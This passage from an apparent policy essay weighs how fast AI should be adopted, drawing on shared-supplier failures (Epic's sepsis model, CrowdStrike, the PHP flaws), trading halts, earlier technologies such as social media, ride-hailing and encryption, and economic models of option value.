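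Some hospitals now set up their own barrier by testing a model before they use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version for five and a half months in 2024 without showing its scores to clinicians. Only after that would the group consider using the model. Such a trial is much shorter than the FDA's review of Bayesian Health's tool, and it tests the model on the hospital's own patients. But the hospital has to choose to run it, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without doing their own validation.

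## How shared dependence lets one failure spread

Hundreds of hospitals relied on the same sepsis model from Epic, so its weaknesses reached all of them. This shared dependence is relevant to the second half of premise 4, the claim that nothing stops AI's failures from spreading.

Shared dependence is separate from the speed of adoption. PHP, the programming language behind most websites, took three decades to spread, yet one flaw in it can expose most of the web. If a hundred hospitals adopted AI within a year but were split evenly among ten unconnected suppliers, a fault in one product would reach only about ten of them.

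Dividing hospitals among more suppliers makes failures smaller but more frequent, so the average number of hospitals that fail each year stays the same. Suppose a hundred hospitals depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. All hundred fail together about once a century. If they are split evenly among ten suppliers, each with the same 1% chance, a group of ten fails about once a decade. Either way, the average is one hospital a year. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if a hundred simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of ten. In medicine they probably would, because patients can go to a neighbouring hospital only if that one is still working.

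### Fire on a grid

A simple model of a forest fire shows how barriers contain a failure and what is lost by adding them. The forest is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and fire passes between cells that share a side. If every cell has trees, one spark burns all 10,000 cells. Clearing *k* evenly spaced rows and *k* evenly spaced columns removes the trees from 200*k* − *k*² cells and divides the rest into (*k* + 1)² blocks. A fire then can't leave the block where it starts.

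| Rows cleared, and columns cleared | Share of cells cleared | Average block, in cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2,450 |
| 4 | 8% | 369 |
| 9 | 17% | 83 |
| 19 | 34% | 16 |

If the forester clears cells at random, large fires remain possible until about 41% of the cells are bare. On a large square grid, a connected mass of trees stretches from one side to the other as long as trees fill more than about 59% of the cells. Clearing 17% at random would achieve almost nothing, since nearly all the remaining trees would still be connected. Clearing the same 17% in straight lines confines a fire to about 83 cells, but the lines have to be complete, because one uncleared cell in a line joins two blocks.

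The cleared strips also grow no timber, even in years without a fire. Suppose each burnt cell loses 20 years of growth. Clearing nine rows and nine columns then saves more timber than it sacrifices if fires start more often than about once in 115 years. If the forest grew back in one year, fires would have to start more often than about once in six years. The case for permanent barriers to failure therefore depends partly on premise 3, because where people can recover quickly, such barriers prevent more loss than they cause only if failures are common.

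In the grid, failures pass from neighbour to neighbour, but a fault in a shared supplier reaches every customer directly. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), describes this second pattern as a hub with spokes. The spokes have no links to each other, but trouble at the hub reaches them all. A firebreak between two hospitals doesn't protect them from a fault in a supplier they share. The firebreak has to go between the hub and the spokes, or the spokes have to differ from one another.

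### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its Windows customers a small file describing new signs to look for, and computers that loaded the file crashed. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was out of proportion to that share because many of the crashed machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the company protected 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 states. The committee's chairman described grounded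 flights, cancelled medical procedures and emergency calls that did not go through.

The mistake was small. The new file required the software to check a 21st value, but the software supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), tests had missed the mismatch because every earlier file accepted any 21st value, so the software never had to read it.

CrowdStrike had a firebreak for its main software, but not for the kind of file that caused the outage. It released new versions of the software to its own staff, then early adopters, then everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent files describing new threats to all customers at once. Since the outage, the company has released those files in stages too, waiting after each stage to check for problems, and customers can decide when and where to install them.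 If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Staged release of AI models works the same way, though it is mostly meant to guard against different dangers.

The company had a reason to send the files to everyone quickly. Meyers compared its service to "community immunity", because the software uses a failed attack on one customer to protect the rest. Staged updates delay that protection for the customers who receive them last. Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* describes the same trade-off for software in general, since built-in update channels make both improvements and faults easier to deliver.

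Recovering took much longer than withdrawing the file. Many customers only had to restart their machines, but some had to delete the file by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, the danger was that updates would arrive too slowly. PHP runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is identifiable, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* (2026). Two decades-old flaws in PHP allowed an attacker to run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said an attack required steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" until frontier AI models made it much easier.

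A developer noticed signs of one PHP flaw in 2024, but nobody fixed it then. According to *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, there was no known way to exploit the flaw, the proposed fixes might have broken existing programs, and the developers could not agree on one. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause. Since two teams with AI tools reported the same old flaw on the same day, attackers with similar tools may soon find such flaws too. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, but could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

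Most of the web depended on a small group of people to repair PHP. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer supported.

Many organisations took their websites down until they could install the fix, including Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its own advice. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (2026) describes one security firm's investigation,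 which found 25 breached servers in four countries. The low count is only partly reassuring, because three of those servers belonged to an organisation with ties to the US government and some intruders may have gone unnoticed.

One likely reason for the small number is a safeguard called address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's code in a different place in memory each time the program runs. An attack that works on one server can fail on the next, even though both run the same software. Engineers built this safeguard long before anyone found these flaws, and it takes far fewer resources than maintaining several rival programming languages. A researcher quoted by TechRadar doesn't expect it to hold indefinitely, because attackers will improve their methods.

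Shared dependence also helped with the repair. The hosting company OVHcloud says in *php2shell* (2026) that it protected more than 6 million websites across 5,000 servers, including sites on eight old versions of PHP for which no official fix existed. The owners didn't have to do anything. If each had run a separate server, many would probably not have heard about the flaw. A hub's ability to fix a fault for everyone who depends on it is a real argument against breaking hubs up, even though the fault can spread the same way.

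CrowdStrike's customers would have been safer with a slow update, whereas PHP's users needed a fast one. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, adds that attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw behind it, so users who are slow to install the fix become easier targets. A staged update that takes hours instead of weeks would reduce both risks, but only if the software's makers can spot a fault within hours.

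### Different models, similar mistakes

An organisation that keeps a second AI supplier can cope with an outage at the first. The second supplier helps against wrong answers only if its model makes mistakes in different cases from the first supplier's model.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same pool of applicants, in random order, and each firm hires the highest remaining applicant on its list.

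In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, worth 2, 1 and 0. Human recruiters rank them imperfectly and independently, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. An algorithm is slightly more accurate, with each wrong pair multiplying the likelihood by 0.46. It ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a recruiter. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, the average total value of the two people hired falls from 2.483 to 2.472. The chance that both firms miss the best applicant rises from 11.6% to 12.7%, because if the algorithm wrongly ranks that applicant last, neither firm has an independent ranking that could correct the mistake.

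The loss in this case is only about half of one percent, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best applicant first 61% of the time. Monoculture is therefore a weak objection to a shared model that is much more accurate than the alternatives. Monoculture matters more to the applicant, because when every employer uses the same model, someone it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply.

Using different models may not solve this. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech. Some people's data was misclassified by every system, and improvements in one system mostly helped people whom another already classified correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 language models. On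 one set of four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Better models also make fewer errors, which offsets some of this. Two independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong in 4% of cases. Two that are each wrong 5% of the time, always in the same cases, are both wrong in 5%. A hospital with the second pair would be better off on most days, but comparing the models' answers would never reveal a mistake.

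### Trading halts

Financial markets have had barriers to failure for decades, so the second half of premise 4 is false as worded. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, and in 1988 American exchanges adopted rules for halting trade in a crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Like a forester's control line, a halt gives people time to act. They can check the news and find buyers, although the halt doesn't remove the cause of the fall.

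A much shorter pause helped on 6 May 2010, when the Dow lost nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halts of the time, but an automatic safeguard at the exchange that trades S&P 500 futures stopped trading in them for five seconds. The American regulators' joint report found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and prices then began to recover. Regulators later added halts for individual shares. Cecchetti and colleagues note that such "flash crashes" have so far done limited damage to the financial system.

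They worry that AI could spread the damage more widely. If many institutions rely on a few models, they may all react to a shock by selling the same assets. One estimate they cite gives ChatGPT over 60% of subscriptions to generative AI. They think existing tools are probably sufficient after adjustment, and suggest that authorities may need to apply trading halts more often and to more of the market, probably with the help of AI. But a halt doesn't fix the faulty model. Financial authorities in the EU cannot regulate AI developers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based elsewhere. The EU's law on digital resilience in finance does cover critical technology suppliers, but only for their cloud services.

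In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that Breeden had rejected this in a letter, telling the committee that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on tests of whether AI agents would herd and so amplify a sell-off. In her June speech, she raised the possibility of safeguards "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. If the Bank required these safeguards soon, they would be in place before the sector came to depend on the technology, but in June they were still a question for research.

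Breeden also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as a Ukrainian programme has allowed since 2022. The same question arises for AI suppliers. A backup that is adequate for one customer may fail if all the original supplier's customers switch to it in the same hour. The suspension of Fable 5 didn't test this because it came too soon after the launch.

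### Selling before the halt

Trading halts may cause some of the selling they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt and doesn't want to hold falling shares through it has a reason to sell at once. That selling pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to sell. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research by Chen and others (2024) showing that prices swing much more as they approach a threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

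China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, and again on 7 January, when it closed within about half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rules that night. In March 2020, American markets reached their 7% threshold on four days but did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them.

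The contrast suggests that the objection applies mainly to badly spaced thresholds. After the first pause in China, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before prices fell another two percentage points, while American traders had a margin of six. A comparison of two countries in different crises is not conclusive, since Chinese investors may have had other reasons to sell. Cecchetti and colleagues also cite evidence that European halts reduce volatility once they take effect, so a halt can calm a market even if fear of it made trading more volatile beforehand.

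AI agents could make this problem worse, because they can calculate the distance to a threshold continuously and sell within a fraction of a second. Shorter halts would weaken the incentive to sell early, since a trader loses little by holding shares through a five-second pause. But five seconds is too short to find out whether a widely used model is faulty, and a halt long enough for that would give the agents more reason to sell before it began.

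## What earlier digital technologies show

China had trading halts in place before stock prices fell in January 2016, but they failed, so a limit that arrives in time can still be a bad one. It therefore matters how fast each earlier technology spread, when someone first showed that it did harm, when the first binding limit came, and whether that limit worked.

### The commercial internet and Section 230

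The American internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995. In February 1996, Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in June 1997 because it also restricted what adults could say to one another.

Section 230 of the same act, a response to two defamation lawsuits, survived. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an online service, was not responsible for what appeared on its forums, which it didn't review. In 1995 another court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable because it did screen its users' posts. The safest policy for a company was therefore to check nothing. Section 230 removed that incentive. Under the law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what other people post, and it can take posts down without losing this protection.

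Courts read Section 230 broadly. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the section protected the company even after it knew about the posts. Congress did not narrow the section substantially until 2018, when it withdrew protection from sites that facilitate sex trafficking or prostitution and created a new criminal offence. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the offence only once and that some of the trade had moved to sites hosted abroad.

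Congress acted early in this case, but the part of its law that lasted, Section 230, removed a limit. People still dispute whether that was a mistake. A small forum could hardly have afforded to host strangers' posts if it had been liable for each one, but the law left large platforms little legal reason to deal with harm they knew about. The episode complicates the argument of Dickinson and Frazier, who would leave most new technology to the common law. Section 230 shielded online platforms from much of the common law, and it has proved as hard to change as the statutes they warn against.

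### Facebook's launch, college by college

The share of American adults who use social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). Facebook spread far faster within colleges. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in groups until September 2006, when it opened to the public. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

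Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered launch to estimate how Facebook affected students. They worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and combined the dates with more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

They used the same method as the study of Italy's ChatGPT block, which economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that 25% of students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 29% afterwards, while at a college still waiting for Facebook the share goes from 24% to 26%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

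(29 − 25) − (26 − 24) = 2 percentage points.

This works only if the two colleges would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The economists estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to a rise from 25 to 27 depressed students in every hundred. The effect was larger among students who were already more likely to become ill, and it grew with time since the launch. It was also larger for students who lived off campus or had less money, which fits the economists' explanation that Facebook led students to compare their lives unfavourably with other people's.

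The survey didn't ask who had an account, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined. This is an advantage over experiments that pay a few people to leave Facebook for some weeks while their friends stay. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) argues more generally that quitting for a few weeks need not reverse the effect of joining for years, and that a teenager who abstains still lives among people who don't. Studies of Italy's ChatGPT block have the same weakness, since they measured a few weeks without a tool that people had already learned to use.

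The study has limits. Facebook reached selective colleges first, and their students already reported worse mental health, though the result held when the economists dropped each group of colleges in turn. Students reported their own symptoms, and only about 37% of those invited responded. Facebook was also a different product then. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critique, points out that it had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival explains about 24% of the later rise in severe depression among students, but they say this depends on strong assumptions. They also warn that their results don't show that social media does more harm than good.

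The study appeared in 2022, although all the survey data existed by 2008. Experiments had found modest harm to wellbeing by 2020, 16 years after the launch. Researchers could have made the comparison a decade earlier, so much of the delay was not due to waiting for symptoms to appear.

### Age limits for social media

An American privacy law that took effect in 2000, before Facebook existed, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data if the site is aimed at children or knows the user is under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking users for their date of birth, but many children entered a false one.

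Australia went further in December 2025. Ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, must now take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Companies can be fined, but children and parents can't. In the first half of that month the platforms cut off about 4.7 million accounts, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). (eSafety is the country's online safety regulator.)

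The number of children affected was much smaller. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed children aged 10 to 15 with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% three months into it. Australia has about two million children of those ages, so roughly 200,000 fewer had an account. A child may have several accounts, and some of those removed were probably idle. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

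Few children needed a clever way around the rules. Half of those who still had an account said that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said that it had guessed their age wrongly. The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* quotes a minister's reply that minimum drinking ages don't achieve full compliance either. But a shop that never asked young customers for proof of age would be at fault and breaking the law. The government also seems to hold the platforms responsible. It has roughly doubled the maximum fine, to A$109.2 million, and its communications minister said in October that she expected the regulator to take five platforms to court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*.

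Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and about three months after it. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. The researchers then compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over, who should differ only in whether the law covered them, and found no clear difference in use. But the study was too small to reliably detect modest effects. Its sample was planned to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, and a far smaller fall would be a success for most laws. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

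A comparison at age 16 also tests the ban where it is likely to be weakest. A boy who turns 16 in a few weeks has years of habit and little reason to give up his account. The ban may matter more to children who are now ten and have never had an account, but nobody will know how it affects them for several years. The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, which is an early sign of a change in expectations.

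Other governments have not waited for these results. More than 20 countries have adopted or proposed age restrictions, according to Infobae's *Más de 20 países prohibieron las redes sociales a menores* (2026). But Perrino (2026) finds in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that more of them favor rules on platform design over outright bans. Britain plans to copy Australia's model in spring 2027. France passed an age limit of 15, but its Constitutional Council struck the law down in August 2026, much as the American court did with the indecency rule in 1997.

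In the United States, limits on platform design came through the courts. In a settlement with 48 states, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to set daily time limits for minors that only a parent can switch off. Many lawsuits against platforms concern product design, partly because Section 230 protects companies from claims about what users post.

### Ride-hailing

Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010. Pew found that 15% of American adults had used a ride-hailing service by 2015 and 36% by 2018. Many people expected ride-hailing to reduce drunk driving.

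Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, found that fatal accidents and deaths rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived in large American cities, and that the increase persisted. They compared road deaths in the two years before and after launch, using the different launch dates in much the same way as the Facebook study. The likely cause is more driving. Traffic, fuel use and delays grew, people registered more new cars, and the effects were larger in cities where more people had previously used public transport or shared cars. Drivers also travel some distance without passengers between rides. The harm therefore fell partly on pedestrians and other people who had never ordered a ride, which makes it an externality.

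Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, using Uber's own records of rides in each neighbourhood. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced total US traffic deaths by 4.0% and alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1%. When they used Uber's launch dates instead, their results were inconsistent and statistically insignificant. They argue that launch dates are a poor measure of use because they explain less than 3% of the variation in rides between neighbourhoods.

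Their objection is strong, but usage records can also mislead, because people may take more rides in places that are becoming safer for other reasons. The objection also applies less to the Facebook study. Nearly all students joined soon after Facebook reached their college, so the launch date was a good approximation of when they started using it. The date of a city's first Uber ride is a poor guide to how many people will be using the service two years later.

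Regulators acted before this dispute was settled. Within months of Uber's launch, California ordered it to stop operating without a licence, but the company carried on. In 2013 the state created a new legal category for such companies, with rules on insurance and drivers' background checks. New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018. The cap limited the fleet's growth, but the city was mainly worried about congestion and drivers' pay, so it is a weak test of whether limits save lives.

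Austin is a better test of whether a city can do without a service once people are used to it. Uber and Lyft left in May 2016, after voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Smaller companies that accepted the rule soon took over much of the business. Residents already had these substitutes when Texas legislators overrode the city's rule a year later and Uber and Lyft returned.

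### A limit that did harm

Strong encryption was legally restricted before the public had much use for it. American law treated it as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Until the late 1990s, they could generally export web browsers only with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French student used computers at his research institute to break one in eight days by trying possible values. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, far too many for any such search.

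The US government feared that criminals and foreign states would use encryption to hide their messages, so it restricted encryption exports. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while officials held a copy of each key. Few people bought it, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a way to use the chip without giving officials a working key. The export controls also failed to keep encryption in the country. Supporters of the program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

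The controls made ordinary people less safe, because banks and shops abroad had to use weak keys or find other suppliers. In 2015, 15 years after the law stopped requiring these export-grade keys, about a third of encrypted websites still accepted them, and researchers discovered that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on them. Encryption obstructs some police investigations, and the argument about access continues, but most experts now regard the 1990s controls as a mistake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions the controls among past efforts to manage new technologies without describing how they ended.

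### A tool without special rules

The spreadsheet arrived with VisiCalc in 1979 and spread through offices along with the personal computer. No legislature set special limits on it, and few people think one should have.

Spreadsheets did cause harm. Researchers have found errors in most of the large spreadsheets they audited. In 2020 England's public health agency lost track of nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests because it used an old file format that ran out of rows. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber linked the resulting delay in contact tracing to more than 1,500 deaths. But a rule on spreadsheets in 1980 would hardly have prevented that failure, and it would have slowed a great deal of useful work.

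Other rules limited the damage from spreadsheet errors. An accountant is responsible for a company's accounts whether she adds them up on paper or in Excel, and auditors check the result. Most spreadsheet errors also hurt the organisation that makes them, which gives it a reason to look for them. Ride-hailing differs because its crashes can hurt pedestrians, who had no say in how many cars were on the road.

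### What hand-picked cases can show

| Technology | Spread in the US | Harm first measured | First binding limit | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial internet | 20% of working-age adults in two years | Varies by harm | 1996, on indecency | No, struck down |
| Social media | From 5% to 79% of adults in 14 years | About 2020 | 2000 on children's data, 2025 on accounts (Australia) | First largely evaded, second partly so |
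| Ride-hailing | 36% of adults in eight years | 2020, disputed | 2013, on insurance and drivers | Not aimed at road deaths |
| Strong encryption | Half of web pages loaded by 2017 | Disputed | Before public use | No |
| Spreadsheet | With the personal computer | From the 1980s, as errors | None | – |

These cases fit premise 2 less well than people who cite social media may expect. In three of the five, governments set a limit before anyone had measured the harm. Those limits failed or missed the harm because they were unconstitutional, easy to get around or aimed at something else. Australia's ban did come late, but so far problems with enforcement have hindered it more than the delay has.

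They also can't show how often fast adoption goes wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 new technologies spread fast and 60 spread slowly, and a tenth of each group did serious harm. Someone who collects warnings about speed will find the four harmful fast ones and may never think of the other 36. A complete list of the ten harmful technologies wouldn't help either, because we would expect four of them to be fast if speed made no difference. The useful comparison is between the harmful share of the fast group (4 in 40) and that of the slow group (6 in 60), which requires counting the technologies that caused no trouble.

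The boilers and social media companies in Torreggiani and colleagues' article are examples chosen in this way. So are encryption and the spreadsheet, which appear here because caution would have been a mistake. Researchers could draw a fairer sample by fixing the list before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every consumer technology that reached half of American households within 15 years. That list would include the DVD player and the digital camera, which nobody cites as a warning. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as serious harm, and after 20 years they still disagree about social media.

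Hand-picked cases can still refute a general claim. Ride-hailing shows that existing licensing laws don't always hold back a popular service, and encryption shows that restricting a technology early isn't always the safe choice.

Besides giving institutions time, a staggered launch can help researchers measure a technology's effects. Facebook admitted colleges in groups because its servers were limited and it wanted to seem exclusive. This accidentally created a comparison group, without which researchers could not have separated Facebook's effect from other causes of student unhappiness in those years. OpenAI, by contrast, released ChatGPT in most of the world on one day. A company that deliberately staggered its launch could improve on Facebook's approach by choosing the order at random, so that the first places were no richer or more troubled than the last. It would also have to share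 data on use, since the ride-hailing studies disagree largely because most researchers had only the launch dates.

### Where AI differs

People keep using AI for different reasons than they keep using social media. A teenager who quits Instagram while friends stay loses touch with them, so a ban that removes everyone at once may help even those who could have quit on their own. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses only the use of the tool. The closest equivalent for AI is competition between firms, because a firm that stops using it may fall behind rivals that don't. Ride-hailing had this commercial pressure too, with Uber and Lyft competing city by city, though Homeland Security Newswire treats it as a difference between AI and earlier science.

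Courts may also be able to act sooner on AI. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provides, but a chatbot composes its own answers. American courts have not settled whether the protection covers those answers. Dickinson and Frazier argue that judges can apply ordinary defamation law when a company's model produces a damaging falsehood, a remedy Zeran did not have against AOL.

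If a government restricted AI by listing products, people would probably switch to unlisted ones more than they have with social media. After the Australian ban, the share of children using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Companies now build general-purpose AI into search engines, phones and office software, so alternatives would be easier to reach. Children do not seem to have replaced social media with AI so far, as their use of chatbots did not change significantly (Holt 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

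Some uses of AI resemble social media closely enough for legislators to treat them together. The European Commission proposed in September 2026 to keep children under 13 off social media, and NTV's *Avrupa, sosyal medyada çocuklara kalkan oluşturuyor. İşte ülke ülke alınan önlemler* (2026) reports that the same proposal covers chatbots. AI companions would be off by default for children, and companies would have to stop them from encouraging emotional dependence. When an office worker uses the same underlying model to check a budget, it is much more like a spreadsheet, since she can inspect the result and her employer bears the consequences of most mistakes. Neither the history of social media nor that of the spreadsheet is a good guide to both uses.

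## When slower adoption is better: the economic models

If a company's AI system makes it easier to defraud strangers, the company may lose nothing from the fraud. When AI causes an externality like this, adopters count the whole gain but only part of the harm, so AI may spread faster than is best for society.

An externality is a reason to charge for a harm or limit it, but not necessarily to delay adoption. If everyone already knew how harmful each use of AI was, a government could tax the harmful uses today and leave the rest alone. Delay is useful only if something improves in the meantime, for example if people learn more about the harms or workers find new jobs.

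### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming. Their example was building on wilderness, but the reasoning applies more generally.

Suppose a benefits agency can hand its decisions to AI but knows that it could never go back. It would gain 10 in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the system works well and brings a further 100, and a 20% chance that it proves harmful and causes a loss of 150. The agency will find out which during the first year, whether or not it adopts the system.

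Adopting now is worth 10 + 80 − 30 = 60 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting a year is worth 80, because the agency can then adopt only if the system is good. Learning whether the system is good is worth 30, since it removes a 20% chance of losing 150, while waiting to find out means giving up 10. Economists call that 30 the option value, or more precisely the quasi-option value.

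OECD's *Quasi-option value* names uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the three conditions for it. If the agency could reverse the adoption, adopting now would be worth 90 and there would be no reason to wait. If it had no chance to learn, waiting would be worth only 50.

Even when all three conditions hold, waiting isn't always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of acting, which may still exceed the costs. If the agency's first-year gain were 40, it should adopt at once. Evidence on the size of option values is also thin. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. Delay can also do irreversible damage, since some patients will die while a hospital waits to adopt AI that would improve diagnosis.

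### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which the paper calls a "disaster". After a disaster, the new technology does damage in every sector that uses it, and only some sectors can switch back. Their example of a sector that can't is secondary schools, which might be unable to stop pupils using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

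Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. The longer none occurs, the less likely people think one is. If *μ* is the believed probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *μ* falls by *λμ*(1 − *μ*) a year. With *λ* at 5%, which means an average wait of 20 years, *μ* takes about 16 years to fall from 20% to 10%.

A sector should adopt once this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from a disaster that leaves it unable to switch back. Sectors differ in how much damage a disaster would do, so there is a threshold *L*, and only sectors with damage below *L* should adopt:

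(*L* − *α*)/(*ρ* − *gN*) = (*α* − e^(−*q*))/(*μλη*) − e^(−*q*)/(*ρ* − *gO*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| *q* | Quality gap (the old technology is e^(−*q*) times as good as the new one) | 0.2 |
| *gN*, *gO* | Yearly improvement of the new and old technologies | 3%, 2% |
| *ρ* | Discount rate, by which future gains and losses count for less | 5% |
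| *μ* | Believed probability that a disaster is coming | 20% |
| *λ* | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
| *η* | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |

A damage of 1 means the yearly harm equals everything the sector produces with the new technology. Suppose damages are spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 3.

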